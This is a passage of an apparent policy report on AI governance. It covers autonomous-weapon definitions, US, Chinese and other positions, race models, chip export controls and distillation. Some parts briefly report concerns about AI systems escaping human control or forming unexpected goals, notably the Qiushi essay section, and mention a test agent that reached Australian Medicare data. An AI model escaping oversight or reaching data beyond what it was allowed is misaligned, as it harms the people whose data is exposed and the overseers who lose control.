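The wording suggests that a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, and hardly any ever will. Commanders want weapons they can stop and whose behaviour they can predict, and a weapon that attacks regardless of target could attack their own troops. China can therefore call for a ban without giving up anything its armed forces are likely to want.

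### One drone under both definitions

Suppose an army has a drone that circles over a battlefield for two hours, searching an area of 20 by 20 kilometres for radar vehicles. Its software compares what the camera sees with stored images. When the software finds a match, the drone dives into the vehicle and explodes, killing the crew. Nobody approves the individual strike, but an operator can call the drone back by radio. The software does not change during flight. Weapons that hunt for radars on their own have existed for decades.

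The drone is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition and fits the expert group's description, because the soldiers chose a category of target and the drone selected the vehicle. Neither the American approach nor the Chinese definition would prohibit it, and small changes make little difference.

| Version of the drone | American approach | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Permitted, after review and testing | Not "unacceptable": an operator can stop it and it attacks one kind of target |
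| Jamming cuts the radio link, so nobody can recall it | Permitted, if the army can still limit its effects | Not "unacceptable": it is still selective and does not evolve |
| The army sends it over a town where it confuses radar trucks with buses | This use is illegal, but the weapon is not | Not "unacceptable", though the attack would break IHL |
| It attacks anything that moves, nobody can stop it, and it rewrites its own targeting in unforeseen ways | Prohibited as inherently indiscriminate | Prohibited |

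Only the last version is illegal under both definitions, and no competent army would order it. The definitions differ more over a drone that attacks anything that moves but can be recalled by an operator. The American approach would prohibit using it wherever civilians might be present, because the drone cannot tell them from soldiers. It would fall outside China's "unacceptable" category because someone can stop it. China's definition is therefore narrower, although China has sounded more willing to support a ban.

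The Chinese working paper also has no rule for the jammed drone. Under its definition, a weapon is "acceptable" only if humans can suspend it at any time, and they can no longer suspend this one. The drone does not fit the paper's definition of "unacceptable" either.

A harder legal problem affects even the basic version. An attacker must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that this duty applies to the specific person or object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. At launch, the operator has checked that radar vehicles are lawful targets and that the area probably contains some. Only the software examines the particular vehicle. In September, the expert group deleted a passage on human review before a strike. If states had followed it, a person would have had to confirm the vehicle before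 the drone dived.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also written rules for military AI outside the UN, where a small group can agree on a text and invite others to join. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It is non-binding and covers all military AI, including the decision support that the CCW talks leave out. Governments that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-risk uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia were not among them.

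The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would have covered early warning and decision support, which the Lima statement does not cover. The United States dropped the passage when it reissued the declaration with its first group of supporters in November 2023.

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) the same year. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and each has ended with a non-binding text.

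- **The Hague, February 2023.** Around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action.
- **Seoul, September 2024.** Sixty-one governments endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States signed. China did not.
- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026.** Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of 20 principles, on matters such as human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them. Neither the United States nor China signed.

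Support fell as the texts became more specific. That explains China's decisions better than those of the United States, because the principles agreed in Spain are close to those in the declaration the United States wrote three years earlier. The change of administration is the more likely reason the United States did not support them.

These texts compete with the UN track because governments can cite them in response to calls for a treaty. A state that has endorsed the Political Declaration can say that it already has rules on military AI, and critics feared that states would use it this way. Supporters reply that armies can adopt good practice now, while CCW members argue over wording. The declaration's standards on testing and oversight are more practical than much of the Geneva text. But a government can withdraw its support for a voluntary text without breaking any law, and the American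 absence from A Coruña shows that a sponsor can quickly lose interest.

### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto a resolution. Britain chaired the Council's first formal debate on AI in July 2023. Secretary-General Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that function without human control. China warned against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse", while Russia doubted that the Council should discuss the subject.

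The United States chaired another debate in December 2024. At a third, which South Korea convened in September 2025, Guterres repeated his deadline and added that decisions on nuclear weapons must rest with humans. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

None of the three debates produced a resolution, but they drew ministers and let AI researchers address them, which the technical talks in Geneva rarely do. Guterres's deadline gave campaigners a date to organise around and coincided with the end of the expert group's mandate, but the CCW will miss the deadline by at least two years.

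### Whether to negotiate without the major powers

The November conference strengthened the case against requiring consensus. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blamed the requirement for "an empty agreement". When one state can block a text, the others make concessions to the state that cares least about reaching agreement. Russia could reject one draft after another on the last night because it would have been content with no mandate.

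Supporters of a treaty could pursue it in another forum. A group of willing states could negotiate on its own, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty by majority vote. It did this in 2013 with the Arms Trade Treaty, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

The usual objection to a treaty without the major powers is that it would bind mainly the states that pose less of a problem. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they did not want to give up mines while Russia kept them. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty could face the same pressure to leave, perhaps sooner, since the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly jamming pushes armies towards drones that need no radio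 link. The CCW talks at least include the major powers. Britain defended the CCW on similar grounds in September, calling for a way forward with broad support.

The record of earlier treaties is more mixed than either side admits. For many years, the mine ban reduced production and trade far beyond its member states, partly by making mines disreputable. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after the General Assembly adopted it by vote, which shows that a major power can join later. But autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines because they are harder to recognise. Two drones may look identical and differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval.

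The choice between a treaty among willing states and the CCW process depends on which danger a government most wants to reduce. A treaty among willing states could restrain many arms exporters and make it harder for smaller armies and militias to buy autonomous weapons, but it would do almost nothing about an encounter between American and Chinese drones in the Taiwan Strait. The CCW process could in principle cover that case, but only with rules that Washington, Moscow and Beijing all accept, and in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

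## Who should set the rules: American, Chinese and other positions

The dispute over autonomous weapons is partly about who may write rules for AI. The United States wants each country to write its own. China wants the UN to have the central role, and in July 2026 it launched an AI organisation based in Shanghai. Most developing countries care more about getting the technology and having a say in how others build it. European governments have gone furthest in regulating AI companies.

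### The American case against global rules

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and 18 months later it told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI. The Biden administration had not proposed binding rules either, but it considered shared guidance useful, while the Trump administration considers it harmful.

The White House science adviser, Kratsios (2026), gives the fullest explanation in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He told governments in New Delhi that slow adoption is the main obstacle to AI's benefits, and that focusing on "speculative risks" slows adoption further. In his view, this focus also protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks is a source of abundance that went unused for decades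 because of fear.

Kratsios supports some regulation. He wants existing rules for each sector updated so that, for example, a medical regulator would judge a diagnostic tool and a transport regulator would judge a self-driving lorry. He also supports national legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

His other argument is about sovereignty. AI governance "must be local", he said, because it should serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and warned that centralised control in the name of safety could make tyranny easier. This is probably the best part of the American case, because any government that captured an authority able to shut down dangerous models anywhere would gain great power. But nobody at the UN is close to creating such an authority.

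Washington also distrusts international institutions. In September 2025 it argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and said it would work with like-minded countries instead, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The White House's AI Action Plan had been blunter that July, accusing international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The United States' heavy defeat in the UN vote on the Scientific Panel must have strengthened its feeling that it would be outvoted.

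The nuclear comparison is weaker than Kratsios suggests. Much of the public fear of nuclear power followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so one could equally conclude that an industry needs strict safety rules to keep the public's trust. Local governance suits a hospital choosing software, but Australia's own laws did not keep an American company's test agent out of the country's Medicare data. Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters if they happen.

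#### Exports as an alternative to common rules

Kratsios offered developing countries American technology in place of common rules. Under the American AI Exports Program, they could buy data centres, chips and models that they would own and adapt to local languages. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help with financing, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help put the systems to use.

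This is a serious offer to a government that needs working systems more than it needs a seat in Geneva. It would also give American companies considerable influence over how AI behaves abroad. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. When a company decides what its chatbot refuses to do, the decision affects all its users, including those abroad whose governments had no part in it.

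#### Trump at Shenzhen

Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also said the risks needed careful management. In September he had called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" and said a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

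Trump later talked of "joint guardrails" with Xi (quoted by jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Such talk is compatible with this position, because a deal with Xi could not bind the United States without Trump's consent.

### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

Trump sounded quite different when he addressed the General Assembly in September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

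The convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

Trump did not explain how AI would solve this. Software could perhaps compare trade records, satellite images and scientific publications, and flag a laboratory whose purchases don't fit its declared work. Inspectors would still have to visit the laboratory, because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make biological weapons. Members would also have to agree on who runs the software and whose data it uses.

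Little seems to have come of the idea. Kratsios did not mention it in New Delhi five months later, and by December 2026 there was no obvious public sign of a working system. The idea was an exception to American distrust of the UN, but it was consistent with American opposition to global rules on AI, because it would have used AI to police a treaty on something else.

### What China proposes

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China called for testing AI according to its level of risk, for equal rights to develop the technology, and for talks at the UN on an international institution to govern it. China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It describes American chip controls in these terms.

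Premier Li Qiang followed the 2023 initiative with an Action Plan on global AI governance in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan was more practical than the initiative, with proposals on computing infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards, energy use and training for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

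China's strongest argument is about representation. Chen Zhimin (2026), writing in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, argues that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone, and that the UN has the most authority to coordinate a response because it has the broadest membership. Chen adds that safety is only part of the subject, because countries should also have a right to develop, use and benefit from AI. He quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

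Beijing treats talks with Washington and work through the UN as compatible. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" and, in the same answer, asked for a central UN role in a "fairer and more equitable" system, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

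Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. None of the countries named in these reports belongs to the European Union or the G7.

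The agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", the same three words China used after the Geneva talks in 2024. Chen lists the organisation's fields of work as development strategies, governance rules, technical standards, training and joint research. None of these published descriptions includes a power to inspect a laboratory or impose a rule on a member. They also leave out how members will vote, who will pay, and how many must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

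WAICO is therefore unlikely to restrain frontier models soon, especially as China seems to be its only member with leading developers. Technical standards may matter more. If members adopt common tests and formats written largely by Chinese engineers, Chinese products will meet them from the start, while foreign suppliers may have to adapt theirs.

WAICO is in some tension with China's support for the UN. China accuses other countries of bypassing the UN with exclusive clubs, yet it has created an organisation outside the UN system, in Shanghai. Chen responds that WAICO is open to all states and supplements the UN's work. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that he did not see WAICO as hostile to the UN.

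### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an unusually stark warning about AI. Writing under the name Qing Yuan, the author said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author added that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

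According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The wording is also somewhat ambiguous, because some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

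The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Most of the other risks Qing Yuan describes are more familiar, such as faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and military software that speeds up decisions until a misjudgement starts a conflict. The essay also discusses inequality at length, citing World Bank figures that put 87% of large models in a few developed countries. That count must be old or use a different definition, because the UN's Scientific Panel credited Chinese institutions with about a third of the notable models released in 2025.

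Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and "small circles" that exclude the global South, and argues that the resulting distrust blocks joint work on risk assessment and military AI. The author proposes remedies including risk monitoring, early warning, emergency response and red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say what the red lines would be, call for slower development or support a single model of regulation.

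Countries should instead begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is realistic about what rivals will agree to, but it is a very slow response to a danger that the author thinks might threaten human survival, and better climate warnings would not help control an escaped AI agent.

### Why Beijing supports the UN

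China's support for the UN could reflect real concern about AI risk, a bid for influence, or both. The *Qiushi* essay is fairly good evidence of concern because it appeared in Chinese, in a journal that Party officials read, and so was probably not written mainly to impress foreign diplomats. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi has also repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control.

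The evidence that China is seeking influence is at least as strong, and more of it consists of actions. Since 2024 China has set up AI centres with the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and South-East Asian countries. Chen reports plans for more with the Arab League, the African Union and Latin America. Chinese texts on AI governance also regularly include complaints about export controls, and a UN forum gives them a large and often sympathetic audience.

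China's published plans do not propose any measure that would burden China itself, such as outside testing of its most advanced models or notice of large training runs. China would have reason to propose such a measure if concern about risk were the main motive. The *Qiushi* warning also does not seem to have made Chinese companies more cautious. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and heads of Chinese laboratories openly discuss AI that improves itself.

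Both motives are therefore probably real, but the desire for influence explains more of what China has done so far. The motives also support each other, since a government that fears losing control of AI has good reason to want to help write the rules. The United States has not offered outside inspection either, so China's failure to propose anything that demanding is evidence of limited concern more than of bad faith.

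### Access, capacity and a seat at the table

The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, has argued at the UN for access to AI, help in building the skills and infrastructure to use it, and a real part in decisions, such as the choice of experts for the Scientific Panel. China works closely with the bloc, which issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China".

Several of its members explained their reasons at the Security Council's debate in September 2025. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to a United Nations transcript. Internet coverage on the continent was 38%, compared with a world average of more than 68%. He also said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for AI, especially in military uses.

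Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that new inventions have often reached Africa as a means for others to dominate it. He cited the ships that took Africans into slavery and the gunpowder that killed many more in the nineteenth century. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with AI.

Some developing countries also want AI safety rules, which complicates the common view that they care about development and leave safety to rich countries. Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems, and said that private developers could not keep escaping public scrutiny. India said in the same debate that standards should address risks as well as make benefits accessible to all, according to George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace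 and Security’*.

The bloc's aims can still conflict. A country that relies on American data centres or free Chinese models may hesitate to support rules that its supplier opposes. Strict rules on releasing models could also deprive poorer countries of the openly available models they can afford to run and adapt. But competition between Washington and Beijing gives these governments some bargaining power, since nothing obvious prevents a WAICO member from also buying American technology.

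### Europe, the middle powers and the AI summits

European governments base their approach on rights and safety law. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, among other things. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened a binding convention on AI for signature the same year. The United States signed it under Biden, but China did not.

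The middle powers, countries with some influence in AI but no hope of matching the United States or China, have mostly tried to bring the two to the same talks. Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India then hosted one each.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
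| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's benefits and wider access to it | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ministers in Seoul went further and agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not endorse the agreement, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined other companies in making voluntary safety commitments.

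The summits' focus had changed by the Paris meeting. Kratsios credits Vice President J.D. Vance with trying to move the conversation there from safety to opportunity. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement, but its objection was nearly the opposite. It thought the text did too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi summit even had "impact" in its name. Kratsios welcomed the change but suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

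The United States and China both signed the first and last declarations in this series, Bletchley and New Delhi. None of the four texts is binding, and neither government had to change anything to sign those two. The New Delhi declaration had far more signatories than Bletchley's but dealt much less with dangerous models. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report and encouraged several governments to set up testing institutes, which may matter more than the declarations.

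### Where the positions really differ

Washington and Beijing are closer on who should set the rules than their speeches suggest. Kratsios wants local governance, and the *Qiushi* essay defends each state's right to choose its own regulatory model. Neither government would let an international body give orders to its companies. They disagree over whether the UN should shape common standards and whether a country may withhold technology on security grounds. Many smaller states want more than either government offers, because local rules give them little control over systems built elsewhere.

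Kratsios treats most international safety work as an obstacle to development. Chinese officials say that development and safety must go together, and European governments tend to see safety rules as a condition for public trust. The African ministers who spoke to the Security Council asked for both development and safety. The disagreement is sharpest when safety measures would slow development, for example if a developer has to delay a model while outsiders test it. The Chinese position of balancing the two does not settle whether to accept the delay, while the American position favours release unless the danger is plain.

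The hardest question is whether rules should cover frontier models themselves, because only a few companies build them and nearly all are American or Chinese. The Trump administration prefers to regulate particular uses. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to its public, but it has not proposed an international equivalent. The EU regulates the developers, including American ones that sell in Europe. But its rules apply mainly to models put on the European market, and may not cover a model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory, such as the agent in the Medicare case.

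## How competition limits what can be agreed

Two governments can both dislike an AI race and still take part in one, because each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can distinguish cases where talking is enough to avoid a race from cases where it isn't.

### Restrain or race

Suppose two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Restraint could mean holding back a model until outsiders have tested it. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs, with higher numbers better for the government that gets them. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

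| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. A government that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also races. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Talks alone can't change this, because even a government that completely believed the other's promise of restraint would gain by racing.

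The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In this game, joint restraint is the best result for everyone, perhaps because a government that raced alone might end up with a system it could not control. But a side that restrains gets nothing if the other side races. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, and restraint is the better choice when *p* is higher.

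Talks help by making each government more confident that the other will hold back. If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to do so, both race, but if frank meetings raise that estimate to 75%, both hold back. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement as long as it expects the other to keep it.

Cooperation is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma if each side has a high enough chance of catching the other cheating. Suppose both have agreed not to race, which gives each side 3. A side that cheats undetected gets 4, but if it is caught, both go back to racing and get 1 each. If the chance of detection is *d*, a cheat can expect 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement once *d* reaches one third.

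The required chance of detection is as low as one third only if each government is certain that the other is honest. If a government gives its rival an even chance of being honest, the requirement rises to one half. The calculation also assumes that detection comes early enough to wipe out the cheat's gains. If a secret programme had already produced a much stronger model, discovering it would not undo the advantage.

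Some subjects look like a stag hunt, or like something even easier to agree on. Neither government gains when a criminal group uses its country's models against banks, or when a machine starts a nuclear war. Slowing the development of frontier models looks like a prisoner's dilemma to anyone who thinks the first country to build a much stronger system will have a lasting advantage, but like a stag hunt to anyone who expects such a system to escape human control. Officials in the same government may disagree about this, so one use of talks is to find out which game the other side thinks it is playing.

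### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early and influential formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

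When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the "enmity" between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. If the leader were any more cautious, the team behind would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake.

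In the model, danger also grows with the number of teams. Less obviously, it grows with how much teams know about each other's capabilities, because teams that can't tell who is ahead take more care. This second result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it is not an argument against sharing safety methods.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI settles everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams can't make agreements or punish each other. The actual race has had many rounds so far, which gives governments chances to reward or punish each other, and precautions such as testing can improve a product. Governments also don't build the models themselves, so their promises of restraint are only as reliable as their control over the companies that do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield,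 2019) argues that the payoffs can change, and that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share in each other's success and lose less if a rival cheats.

Even so, the formula covers much of the argument over American policy towards China. A bigger lead and less hostility both leave more room for caution. Export controls may increase both the lead and the hostility, so the model can't show whether they make the race safer.

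### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, through export controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau tightened the original rules a year after issuing them, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the modernisation of China's armed forces as the reason. It added more rules in December 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models.

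The Trump administration then moved in both directions. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. In between, it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 it went further and opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would consider each application, on several conditions:

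- American customers must not have to wait longer for the chip because of sales to China.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm what the chips can do.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The same rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations abroad. So on paper, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore. On 31 May, two weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

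#### The rule of 16 November 2026

The next tightening of the rules covered rented computing power. A Chinese developer that can't import enough chips can pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, for time on American chips there and train its model over the internet. The new rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of the bureau's measure of processing performance, or roughly 750 H200 chips.

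The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Brazil and Indonesia had joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization four months earlier, but the bureau gives diversion as its only reason. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's purpose, which is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". This wording supports Beijing's belief that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI in general, not just the Chinese military.

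The bureau announced the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. According to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury's role is odd because the department also leads the AI talks with China. Less than a week earlier, Bessent had publicly offered Beijing an exchange of testing practices.

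Agencies rarely credit their rules to someone else, so the Commerce Department may have wanted to distance itself from this one. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, describes an administration divided over chip sales, with Bessent challenging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick earlier that month. Whatever the reason, Chinese officials can't easily treat Bessent as a friendly negotiator whom other departments undermine.

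China objected the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still greeted Trump at the airport that week, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

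#### Chips as a bargaining chip

Washington has refused to trade chips for safety commitments, but it has traded export controls for other concessions. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. China then expanded its own controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened to call off his planned meeting with Xi. Eleven days after the two presidents met in Busan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year.

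A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that rare earths, unlike promises about AI safety, can get the United States to change its export controls. That conclusion would give Beijing little reason to make its best offers in the US–China AI Dialogue. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that minerals were under discussion again in November 2026, as a deadline for a deal on them approached.

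### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, is now common in Chinese industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. This comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, but it saves computing power. Chip controls therefore make it more attractive, and when it succeeds, it makes the controls less effective.

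At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation might be theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against actual theft and made no concrete commitments. By 27 July, China had publicly protested against an American threat of AI sanctions, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), and accused American companies of training on Chinese models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

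On 8 September, twelve days before the two governments' first talks on AI in New York, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, and warned of countermeasures against any attempt to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

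Both governments have a point. Distillation is common and legal, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and American investigators say that Chinese developers hid behind fake accounts and proxy networks to get that output. The fact that distillation is common and legal doesn't justify obtaining output this way.

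Accounts also differ on how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese companies' operations called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, the chip controls work except that distillation lets Chinese companies get around them, which Washington could stop. Those companies would keep advancing even without distillation if the other two people are right.

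Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, is probably the most direct obstacle to a technical exchange on safety. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers give it many hard tasks and record what it does. If the model is strong, a complete record is also excellent training material for a weaker one. An American laboratory that shared its test records with Chinese counterparts could give them the skill it was worried about, so Washington has a good reason to discuss testing methods but withhold the results.

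Distillation might become a subject for negotiation. China has already said that it could act against theft, and a promise to close down fake accounts would be easier for it to accept than a limit on its models. Washington would have to say exactly which conduct it considers theft, because a general campaign against distillation gives Beijing nothing specific to agree to.

### Open-weight Chinese models

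A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret, while many Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download, change and run the model without asking permission.

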